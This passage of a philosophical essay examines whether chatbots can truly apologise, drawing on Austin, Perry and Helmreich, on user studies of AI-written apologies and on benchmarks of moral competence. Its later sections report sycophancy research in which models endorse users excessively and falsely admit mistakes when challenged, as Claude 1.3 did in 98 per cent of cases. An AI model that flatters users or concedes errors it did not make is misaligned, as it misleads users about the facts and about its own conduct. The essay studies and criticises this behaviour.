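One of these arguments relies on J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences perform an act rather than describe something. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out because the umpire has said so. Austin called such utterances performatives and counted "I apologise" among them. In *How to Do Things with Words*, published from his 1955 Harvard lectures, he contrasted it with "I repent", which describes the speaker's state of mind, and "I am sorry", which is partly a description and partly an apology. Copilot said only that it was "really sorry to hear that", so it did not use the plainest performative form.

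Magnus and colleagues conclude that a chatbot might be able to make assertions and still be unable to apologise. An apology also requires the right kind of agency and social position, just as calling a player out requires being the umpire.

Austin's account of how performatives fail complicates this conclusion. He separated misfires, in which the speaker does not perform the act, from abuses, in which the speaker performs it insincerely. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and announces its name has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. But a man who promises to pay and secretly intends not to has still made a promise. An apology without sorrow is likewise an abuse, so if feelings were all Copilot lacked, its apology would be hollow but would still count as an apology.

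Critics need to show instead that a chatbot's apology misfires, as in Austin's example of baptising penguins. Whether it does depends partly on whose apology it is. A company can authorise a spokesman to apologise on its behalf, as a shipyard can authorise someone to name a ship. If Copilot is apologising for something it did itself, it needs no authorisation, but the fault has to be its own.

### Knowing that it was you

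That last condition raises again Magnus and colleagues' doubt that a chatbot can believe "I did it", even if it can believe other things. The American philosopher John Perry gave the best-known illustration of the difference between these kinds of belief in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several circuits he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

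A chatbot could likewise store the fact that Copilot gave a wrong answer on Tuesday without connecting that fact to itself. An apology based on this information would be like Perry apologizing on behalf of the unknown shopper.

Perry's first-person belief changed what he did, which also suggests that a change in behaviour can be evidence of such a belief. Chatbots sometimes show a limited form of this. When the user objected to Llama's reasons, Llama withdrew them, as a speaker withdraws her own claims. But a developer can insert a false answer into the record of a conversation and label it as the model's. A model that apologised for that answer would be responding to the label. A forged letter might deceive a person in the same way, but people can usually check the letter against their own memories. The argument is therefore a good reason for doubt about present chatbots, though it doesn't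 show that no chatbot could keep track of what it had done.

### Pretending that a chatbot has apologised

Even if chatbots cannot assert or apologise, it might still be useful to treat them as if they did. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that users expect to be true and that feels to them like somebody telling them something. In 2023 Fintan Mallory proposed that users who treat chatbots as speakers engage in a kind of make-believe and need not be deluded.

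Mallory borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton. A child playing firefighter climbs onto the sofa and pretends it is a fire engine. She cares about the imaginary engine, and a bathtub would do as well as the sofa. A friend who tells you to find Orion's belt and look upwards is also using a fiction, since there is no hunter in the sky. But neither of you is interested in the hunter, only in the real star that the fiction helps you find.

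Magnus and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that make-believe assertions work like talk of Orion's belt, which directs attention to real stars. A user who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol can pretend that it is telling her something, and if the chatbot is reliable, she learns something about ethanol. They deny that apologies work this way. If she pretends that the chatbot is sorry, she only adds to a story about the chatbot, as the child adds to her story about the fire engine, and the pretence does not direct her attention to anything outside the story.

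They consider a character in a computer game who apologises for stealing from the player's character. The apology is harmless fiction about a fictional theft. If the character apologised instead for forgetting the player's real birthday, the birthday would be real, but the player would still have to imagine the attitude behind the apology. They also consider whether users of companion chatbots such as Replika might be playing a role-playing game. They answer that Replika's website advertises a companion "who cares", which invites users to take the relationship seriously and forget that it is a game.

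Magnus and colleagues weaken their contrast between apologies and assertions by making an exception for better chatbots, whose apologies would match their mistakes and so inform the user about them. Pretending that such a chatbot was sorry would be useful in the way that pretending Orion has a belt is. But pretending that a chatbot makes assertions is also worthwhile only if those assertions are reliable. The contrast is therefore mostly a difference in reliability between chatbots' statements and their apologies, which developers might remove.

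However, the user would gain only information, and a victim usually wants more than that. Drivers also learn from a dashboard warning light that something has gone wrong, but they don't feel that the car has made amends.

Pretence might have a different kind of value. Some therapists ask a patient to imagine an absent person in an empty chair and talk to them. A woman whose father died without apologising might imagine him apologising, and find it easier to stop being angry. That benefit would be real even though the apology was imagined, and Magnus and colleagues overlook it when they ask what such pretence could be for. But the woman would be making peace with the past by herself, knowing that her father had never apologised.

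### What an apology is supposed to repair

Magnus and colleagues describe apology as a technology for repairing relationships. It stops annoyance at a small offence from growing into a grievance, and after a serious offence it can weaken resentment and open the way to forgiveness. On their account, it can do this only if both parties recognise each other as moral agents and the offender can change his behaviour intentionally. Smith calls apologies dialectical, meaning that an apology's meaning for the victim and its meaning for the offender tend to strengthen each other.

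Smith describes apologising to his dog for neglecting it. The dog cannot understand or accept the apology, but Smith thinks it could still have much of the meaning for him that an apology to a person would. A user who has abused a chatbot might find apologising to it meaningful in the same way. Magnus and colleagues point out that this gives no support to the idea that a chatbot can apologise to a user, since neither dogs nor the dead can apologise to us.

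They give three reasons for thinking that chatbots are not moral agents of the required kind. First, chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, though some philosophers dispute this. Second, chatbots remember too little to make plans or sustain long relationships. Third, chatbots apologise whenever a user complains, which on their account is like a person apologising only to smooth things over, without caring whether he has done anything wrong. His words may show deference, but they cannot reconcile him with the victim, because he has no view of what happened for the victim to agree with.

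### Apologies that nobody feels

In 1988 the United States Congress apologised on behalf of the nation for interning Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In the Civil Liberties Act, it called the internment a grave injustice, blamed it on racial prejudice, wartime hysteria and a failure of political leadership, and provided $20,000 for each surviving internee. The apology met most of the criteria on Smith's list. But Congress has no mind and so cannot feel sorrow, and more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives voted against the bill. If this was a real apology, then a party can apologise without feeling sorrow.

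Helmreich provides a theory that would explain why. He imagines that Jack has betrayed Jill's secret and she confronts him. In answer to her questions, Jack says that he told people, that it was wrong, that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he won't do it again. He has asserted nearly everything that a good apology would convey, but he has not apologised, and Jill is still waiting for something.

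Helmreich doesn't think that showing regret is what makes an apology work, though it is natural to suggest that Jack has only reported his. He compares regret to a lamp in a room. Reporting it is like passing a note under the door to say that the lamp is on, while expressing it is like raising the blind. He agrees that showing a feeling can matter, and that crying with a mourner usually comforts him more than telling him that you feel bad. But suppose you wait outside a man's office to apologise, fully convinced that you wronged him, and feel nothing in particular when he comes through the door. You should still apologise, and it would be absurd to let him walk past because you felt no pang. If "regret" means only the settled opinion that you did wrong, expressing it adds nothing to what Jack told Jill.

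Helmreich concludes that an apology is a way of taking a stance. Someone who announces "I'm for the strikers!" supports them by saying so, and commits herself to supporting them later. In the same way, an offender who apologises begins to treat the victim as someone it was unacceptable to wrong. He accepts that he owes her repair, even though no repair will be enough, and gives her the power to hold him to this.

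Congress could take this stance without feeling anything. It accepted a claim about the internees by voting for it, and the Act gave the internees something they could demand. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further and argues that a group can feel guilt if its members are jointly committed to feeling guilt as a body, even if no individual member feels a pang of guilt. On Helmreich's account, an institution can apologize whether or not Gilbert is right.

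The obstacle to Copilot's apologising would then be that the user cannot hold it to anything, not that it lacks feeling. Copilot has no money to repay the user with, and the user can't usefully reproach it next week for failing to make things right. But the user might be able to hold the company to something. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages to Jake Moffatt after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

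If Microsoft announced that it would refund losses whenever Copilot admitted to a bad answer, Copilot's "sorry" would give the user an enforceable claim to a refund, and it would be reasonable to call it an apology from Microsoft. Without such a policy, Copilot's offer to "help make things right" sounds like a commitment but gives the user nothing to claim.

A critic might say that institutional apologies are a poor model because people distrust them. Associations Now's *How to Make an Apology Matter* (2026) says that companies often regret the damage to their profits or reputation more than their error. For a remedy, it quotes the business professor Jim Detert, who thinks that apologies usually lack a pledge to stop, with noticeable follow-through. This remedy, which doesn't call for more feeling, fits Helmreich's account fairly well.

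The comparison with institutions is limited, though, because people wrote the Civil Liberties Act, argued about it and understood what internment had done to those who suffered it. The case shows that an apology can work when no single mind feels sorrow, but not that it can work when no mind understands the wrong. Helmreich's account also requires the apologiser to have accepted a claim about how people ought to treat the victim. If nobody at Microsoft has considered the user's complaint and Copilot cannot accept moral claims, nobody has taken that stance.

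### Memory and indiscriminate apologies in 2026

Some of the premises about chatbots are now more dated than the philosophical arguments. Magnus and colleagues wrote that many chatbots kept nothing once a user closed the window. They acknowledged that better versions could draw on earlier conversations, but noted that free versions often could not and that users might turn the feature off for privacy. The feature has since become more common. By 2026, Channel 24's *Разговоры с искусственным интеллектом незаметно стирают нашу личность*, a Ukrainian news item on how chatbots affect their users, had reported that language models can accumulate a history across sessions.

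If Copilot had been able to search its earlier conversations, it might have found the answer that cost the user $130. It could then have acknowledged the facts, which is the first of Smith's features, or pointed out that it had warned the user to check. So the premise that chatbots forget everything is no longer generally true.

But such memory typically consists of stored notes or old conversations that the software adds to the model's input. The model can consult this text without necessarily treating it as its own past. Magnus and colleagues also argue that a chatbot's better performance after an apology does not show that the apology expressed a change of heart. That is right, but an improvement caused by the apology would be better evidence than one that merely followed it, and researchers can test whether the apology was the cause.

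The premise about indiscriminate apologising has held up better, although the evidence is indirect. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, of 11 models, including GPT-5. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

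A model that so readily agrees with a user about a quarrel with somebody else will probably agree when the user complains about the model, but the study did not test this, and developers have since released newer models. Tests of whether models apologise for things they did not do provide more direct evidence.

### What people want from a machine that has made a mistake

Users respond to these apologies, whatever philosophers conclude about them. In a preregistered study, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Magnus, Buccella, D'Cruz and colleagues asked 162 online participants to compare three kinds of apology. A rote apology used a stock phrase, an explanatory one described what had gone wrong, and an empathic one acknowledged how the user might feel. Participants saw a chatbot make a mistake (a biased answer, a fabrication or a factual error), apologise and correct it, and then chose between pairs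 of responses.

Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the biased answer and had no clear preference after the invention. The general preference makes sense even if nobody believed the chatbot was sorry, because an explanation may help a user avoid the same problem. But it helps only if it is true, and Gemini's reference to its "subconscious bias" shows how easily a chatbot can produce a plausible but false explanation. The study also measured which apology people liked better, so a participant could prefer the empathic version without forgiving anyone.

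Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and others in which people judged a robot more competent and likeable, and felt closer to it, when it apologised. People who saw the service as a relationship responded particularly well to an apology, while those who saw it as a transaction preferred compensation. Many Copilot users probably belong to the second group and would prefer the $130 to an apology.

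In *AI Apology* (2024), Hadassah Harland and colleagues reviewed studies from 2020 to 2023. They sorted what researchers had varied into five elements (outcome, interaction, offence, recipient and offender), found inconsistencies across the field, and called for more attention to long-term outcomes. Long-term outcomes matter here because a user who feels better at the end of a conversation may stop trusting the chatbot within a month.

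### Apologies that people suspect a machine of writing

More research concerns people who have a chatbot write their apologies. In October 2026 the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* published two preregistered experiments by Cao and Li, which Lee (2026) describes in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on why AI-written apologies seem less sincere. The participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In the first experiment, 546 participants played an instructor receiving an apology from a student on a teaching platform. In the second, 561 judged a thank-you letter to a teacher. Each message came with a clear sign that AI had helped to write it, an ambiguous sign, or no sign.

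The signs made the messages seem less sincere, and clearer signs had a larger effect. The signs accounted for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in ratings for apologies and 9 per cent for thanks, once other factors in the design are set aside (partial eta squared of 0.138 and 0.089). Lee calls these effects medium or larger by the standards of social science.

Some participants first watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They became more suspicious of a later message that showed no sign of AI, and the suspicion lowered their ratings of its sincerity. People who write their own apologies could therefore seem less sincere because other people use chatbots. But the participants were imagining themselves as teachers, and they might have reacted differently to an apology from a friend.

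People rarely seem to suspect that AI wrote a message unless something prompts them to. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 Americans aged 18 to 84. They told some participants that a person had written the message, some that AI had, some that it could be either, and the rest nothing. According to Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, participants who knew that AI had written the message called the sender lazy and insincere. Those who were told nothing viewed the sender as favourably as those who believed that a person had written it. Frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others when told nothing.

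Molnar's later work suggests that people are judging the sender's intentions. WEMU's *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (2026) describes two experiments with over 1,000 people. Participants doubted friendly messages that AI had written but found hostile ones as authentic as a person's. Molnar had expected them to doubt both, since both are equally easy to fake. He suggests that people who receive an angry message look for the problem it raises, while people who receive a kind one wonder what the sender meant by it. If he is right, people are unusually likely to doubt an apology once they learn that a machine wrote it.

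The penalty is smaller when more of the apology is the sender's own. Glikson and Asscher found in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (2023) that people who used only one of three available AI tools did not seem less authentic. They think that with light use, what a person sends stays closer to what she intended.

Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* describes how a judge in Christchurch sentenced a woman who had sent letters of apology to him and to her victims. The judge asked two AI tools for a letter of remorse and recognised the results in her letters. He had no objection to the use of AI, but he thought a computer-generated letter told him little about whether she was sorry. He reduced her sentence by 5 per cent, although her lawyer had asked for 10.

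Studies of companies' apologies show the same tendency less consistently. In *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness*, 464 participants judged apologies more sincere when they believed a human had written them, and a warm tone increased the difference. But *Image Repair Differences Between Human and AI-Generated Messaging* (2026) found no significant differences among baseball fans who read the Chicago White Sox owner's real apology for a season of 121 losses, an AI-generated one, or no message. This result is weak evidence about AI apologies, since the owner's own letter had no detectable effect either.

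### Why acceptance does not show understanding

If the user had replied to Copilot, "Thanks, I appreciate that," the reply would not be enough to show that the apology had worked, or that Copilot had understood what it was doing.

Zhu and Molnar's experiment shows why that inference fails. Participants read messages from the same source but judged them differently depending on what the researchers had told them about it, even though the source's understanding, if it had any, stayed the same. In Cao and Li's experiments, the video made people doubt messages that gave no sign of AI, so rejection is no better a guide to the writer's understanding than acceptance. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) similarly reports that AI created more closeness than people did, but only when participants thought it was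 human.

People may also accept an apology for reasons that do not depend on the speaker's mind, such as wanting to end an awkward conversation or being content with the corrected answer. Szanton et al. (2025) cite research in which apologies made four- and five-year-olds more forgiving, which suggests that the habit of responding to apologies starts early. A habit that has long been useful with other people could easily carry over to a machine that uses the same words.

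Hieronymi wrote that a victim who accepts an apology in some way ratifies the offender's change of heart. A victim can ratify that change only if it has happened, and accepting the apology cannot create it, though Hieronymi's point may explain why acceptance seems to prove so much. If the user later learned that Copilot would have apologised whatever its earlier answer had been, they could reasonably take back their thanks.

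## Whether models apply moral concepts or imitate their application

If a user's thanks cannot show that Copilot understood its own apology, we need another way to find out what chatbots understand. People who think that understanding a word means using it skilfully would test how well chatbots apply words such as "wrong", "excuse" and "fault". Chatbots do well on simple versions of this test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), participants rated a language model's moral evaluations more highly than other people's, although the model did not pass for human. But a speaker might give good answers just by recalling what people usually say about such cases.

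### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether models have moral competence as well as moral performance. A model shows moral performance if it gives morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. One of the colleagues, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the roadmap to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service.

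Suppose two advisers tell a man not to lie to his wife about where he was last night. One thinks that his wife deserves the truth. The other has noticed that questions containing "lie" and "wife" usually get the answer no. If the man then explains that he was arranging her surprise party, only the first adviser has a reason to reconsider.

A model that reasons morally and one that reproduces the look of moral reasoning may give the same answers. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling them apart the facsimile problem. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides on the roadmap, includes a photograph of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if his questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for the tiny movements people made when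 he reached the right number.

Moral tests written for people do not settle whether models apply moral concepts or imitate their application, because most of these tests are in the models' training data, along with the answers and commentary. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions on which a memorised pattern would give the wrong answer. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a very unusual set of family relationships. A model that had learned only how people write about complicated families might condemn the arrangement as incest, although no relatives had had sex with each other.

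They also want researchers to ask each question in several wordings and formats, citing models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply. Researchers should then vary the facts of the case, both those that matter morally and those that don't. Planning a surprise party can make a lie acceptable, so a competent model would change its verdict when told about the party, but not when told that the lie happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

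Cultural differences are harder to deal with. A test of "forgive" might penalise a model for saying that a family elder can forgive on a victim's behalf, though some communities accept this. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may eventually need separate tests.

Passing all these tests would be good evidence that a model's answers depend on the right facts and will keep doing so in new cases. That matters to anyone who wants to use a model to help allocate organ transplants. A sceptic could still call the model a very good imitation, but that objection becomes less convincing as the tests get harder. If Hans had solved new sums with nobody in the room, it would have been unreasonable to deny that he could do arithmetic. However, passing would not show that the model cared about the people in the cases, because the tests concern only which facts affect its answers. May doesn't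 think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Finding what matters in an untidy story

Most existing tests don't check whether a model can pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation for itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Nearly all the papers used cases that somebody had already reduced to the relevant facts. For example, a model read that a man "stole" a drug for his dying wife, so it did not have to notice the theft among the other events of his week. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

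Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without this help in two experiments with the same six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models and a group of ordinary people read short stories and answered five questions. They picked out the morally relevant features, said how important each was, explained why it mattered, reached an overall judgement and said what else they would want to know. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, without rating them on a fixed scale.

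Kilov and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If two competitors have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The human answers had a score of 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would beat them in about 58 per cent of comparisons.

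The first experiment used 12 stories from published tests, such as one about a doctor with enough medicine for only one of two patients. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any question. Four models did better at picking out the relevant features, led by GPT-4o with a score of 0.33.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, took out morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than the human group at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, Gemini −0.21 and DeepSeek's model −0.14, so they would win between 41 and 47 per cent of comparisons with the human group. The other three models did about as well as the human group. No model did worse than the human group at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini did better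 at noticing what information was missing.

This reversal is moderate, though Kilov and colleagues call it striking. They also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. The stories in the second experiment were new as well as untidy, so we cannot tell how much of the decline came from their being unfamiliar. Still, the result suggests that the three weaker models were better at discussing moral considerations than at finding them. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

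Kilov and colleagues also asked professional moral philosophers to answer the new stories, and their answers did no better than the other participants'. Philosophers may be no better at this than anyone else, or the people comparing the answers may have been unable to recognise the difference. The second possibility would be a problem for both experiments, since the same kind of people judged the models.

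### A pessimistic benchmark reconsidered

Seth Lazar, a co-author of both the survey and the experiments, has since defended a more optimistic view. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025. Philosophers wrote criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected, and another model checks a chatbot's answer against them. Strong models typically met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

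Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might mention, while the models wrote ordinary analyses, which have no room for every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored 68 to 72 per cent.

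They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rules, for example by combining two requirements or by insisting on one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers had not changed.

This is a good reason not to treat the original scores as proof of poor moral reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning is good, because very small models did almost as well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewriting, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. But it could also mean that a list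 of sensible considerations is easy to produce, in which case the test cannot distinguish moral competence from an imitation of it.

The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Most of the extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as separating facts from assumptions. The two sides had about the same number of unique points about consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar admit that some of the extra points may not count as moral considerations. They also note that nobody knows whether 60 per cent is good or bad, because no human wrote an ordinary analysis for comparison. They do not claim to have shown that models judge for the right reasons.

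Other researchers have also blamed the tests. RIET Lab gave 12 leading models a small benchmark on applying moral principles, and attributes a large share of their low scores to the task's format and framing. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, saying that today's systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It recommends putting a hard question to one of the best models. Doing so can reasonably correct the impression that chatbots only produce platitudes, but one impressive conversation is weak evidence of understanding. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, also impressed visitors, but he was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues.

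### Verdicts that change with the telling

Format can change a model's verdicts as well as lower its scores. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each story in several ways without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then said who was to blame: the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

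Models' answers vary slightly because their output is partly random, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva first repeated the original questions. The verdicts varied for 4 to 13 per cent of the stories, depending on the model. Small irrelevant edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is no more than chance would explain. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 per cent, and retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect.

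One narrator questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The story ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced this question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three models blamed him.

Not all of these changes are mistakes. People tell stories in their own favour, so it is sensible to trust a narrator's account of a quarrel less than a neutral report. A man who is certain he did nothing wrong may also seem less considerate than one who worries that he did. But his confidence afterwards does not change what he said to his girlfriend over the tea, and it is hard to see why it should make him to blame for a quarrel that would otherwise be nobody's fault.

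The way the researchers asked for a verdict is harder to defend as morally relevant. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the original stories. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent. Four "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were not much more consistent.

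Giving the models only the story, without asking for a verdict, changed more than half of the outcomes. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38 per cent to 9 per cent, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. This comparison is less reliable, because another model had to work out what verdict each reply implied. People also respond differently to a friend's account of a quarrel than to a questionnaire about it. Still, someone who uses a chatbot for moral advice normally just tells it the story, so they may never see the stern judgments that the models gave when asked for a verdict.

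The user's identity can also affect how wrong a model rates an act. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 12,000 short conversations. In each one, the user mentioned having one of 20 professions and discussed ordinary work problems without expressing a moral opinion. The user then asked for a rating from 0 to 100 of how wrong a single act was, such as cheating or breaking a promise.

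The average ratings for every act differed with the user's profession. GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss. Its average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points between professions, and was much lower for community organisers than for debt collectors. Ratings for killing varied much less, especially Gemini's, which were close to 100 for every profession.

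The wrongness of cheating does not depend on who asks about it, so these results count against the models, though ambiguous wording may explain some of the differences. "Breaking the law" covers both murder and crossing the road at a red light, and a model may interpret it as protesting when the user is a community organiser and as fraud when the user is a debt collector. People would probably also think of different examples. Fourie and colleagues could have reduced this ambiguity by describing particular crimes. They also had no condition without a profession, because the models tended to assume one anyway, so we know that the ratings differed but not which profession distorted them.

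### Admitting fault when one was right

A more direct test of whether a model understands wrongdoing is whether it apologises for a mistake it did not make. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many tablets to take, and it correctly answers one. The user later complains that it told her to take two. The chatbot can see that it did not make this mistake by checking its earlier answer in the conversation. It needs no memory of other conversations and no theory of who deserves blame.

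| | The chatbot was wrong | The chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|
| The user complains | It should admit the mistake | It can express sympathy, but should not admit a mistake |
| The user does not complain | It should own up if it notices | It has nothing to apologise for |

A chatbot that apologises whenever a user complains will admit to mistakes it made, but also to mistakes it didn't make. Researchers therefore have to compare how often a chatbot admits real mistakes with how often it admits imaginary ones. If the two rates are equal, the user can't tell from an admission whether the chatbot made a mistake.

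The best-known early results were poor. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked five chatbots factual questions, then replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The researchers treated this as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They traced it partly to training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

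Those chatbots are now long out of date. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, most of them from 2024 and a few from 2025. They measured whether the models changed their answers under pressure, not whether they apologised. Each question had two possible answers, and the pressure was a remark that experts or most people favoured one of them, with no reason given. Kim and Flanigan compared two rates:

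- the harmful rate, which is how often a model gave up a correct answer under misleading pressure;
- the beneficial rate, which is how often it corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure.

The beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate is above 1 if a model was more likely to change its answer when it should than when it should not. On factual questions, this ratio averaged 1.58 across the nine models, and the better models usually had the highest ratios. Under strong pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 6.4 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 20.9 per cent of its wrong ones. On moral questions the average ratio was 1.04, so the models followed good and bad pressure about equally.

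Simple instructions did not help. Telling the models to judge independently of what others thought reduced the average harmful rate on moral questions from 37 to 16 per cent, but it also reduced the beneficial rate from 37 to 17. Asking them to reason step by step raised both rates to about 51 per cent.

Before any pressure, the models chose the benchmark's answer to the moral questions only 50.3 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. If a model's first answers are no better than guesses, we would expect it to respond equally to helpful and misleading pressure, because both push it away from a guess. The experiment therefore shows that these models could not use the benchmark's moral standard to resist pressure, but not that they had a moral view of their own and abandoned it as readily for bad reasons as for good ones.

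The factual results are more useful here, and they suggest that by 2024 some models could keep to a correct answer much better than the chatbots of 2023. But the two figures are not comparable. Kim and Flanigan's models were told that other people disagreed, whereas the earlier chatbots were told that the user thought they were wrong. A model can also apologise "for the confusion" and then repeat its correct answer, which would count as resistance in one experiment and perhaps as a false admission in the other. Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky's study covered some newer models, but not complaints about the models themselves.

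Even a false admission can have several explanations. The user's complaint may make the chatbot doubt its answer. The chatbot may know that it was right but apologise because raters have rewarded such replies. Or it may confuse being complained about with being at fault, which would be a mistake about the concept itself. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same chatbot a transcript of the tablet conversation, with the names changed, and asking whether the adviser owes an apology. If it says no but still apologises in its own conversation, it can apply the concept to others but fails to apply it to itself. A person who did this would seem timid or insincere rather than ignorant of what an apology is.

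### How consistent people are

People do not pass these tests perfectly either. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's. Many people also apologise when somebody bumps into them, even though they have done nothing wrong. One question in the Stanford slides is whether we could prove that people are morally competent by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models.

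If the standard were perfect consistency, we probably could not credit people with moral concepts either. A juror whose verdict depends partly on which lawyer spoke last still understands guilt. Greenberg distinguishes having a concept from fully mastering it, so a person can have a concept and still make mistakes that full mastery would rule out. The same should apply to models, so changing its verdict in a fifth of cases does not show that a chatbot lacks the concept of blame.

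People also have an advantage in experiments that ask the same question twice, because they remember their first answer and may repeat it to avoid looking foolish. The models in these studies had no memory of their earlier answers. Some of people's apparent consistency may come from memory and pride, and we do not know how consistent they would be without them.

Still, there is good reason to demand more evidence from a model than from a person, because the model is more likely to be recalling its answers. Inconsistency is useful evidence of what the answers depend on, so its kind matters more than its amount. People also waver over close cases, but a model that reverses its judgment because its instructions were moved to a different place in the prompt is responding to something irrelevant to blame.

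Snoswell and colleagues propose a standard that people could meet. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Under this standard, two judges can disagree about the boyfriend and the tea, but a single judge should not switch from blaming him to excusing him because the form has a different layout.

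### What each side can claim

Those who think that understanding is skilled use can claim that models recognise most of the considerations philosophers think relevant, and explain them about as well as people do. They can also point out that models' verdicts change mostly in hard cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54 per cent of comparisons, while verdicts that the other party was at fault changed in only 9 per cent. We would expect roughly this pattern from someone who grasps clear cases of wrongdoing and is unsure about borderline ones. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities that people have to varying degrees, so on that account this could count as partial understanding.

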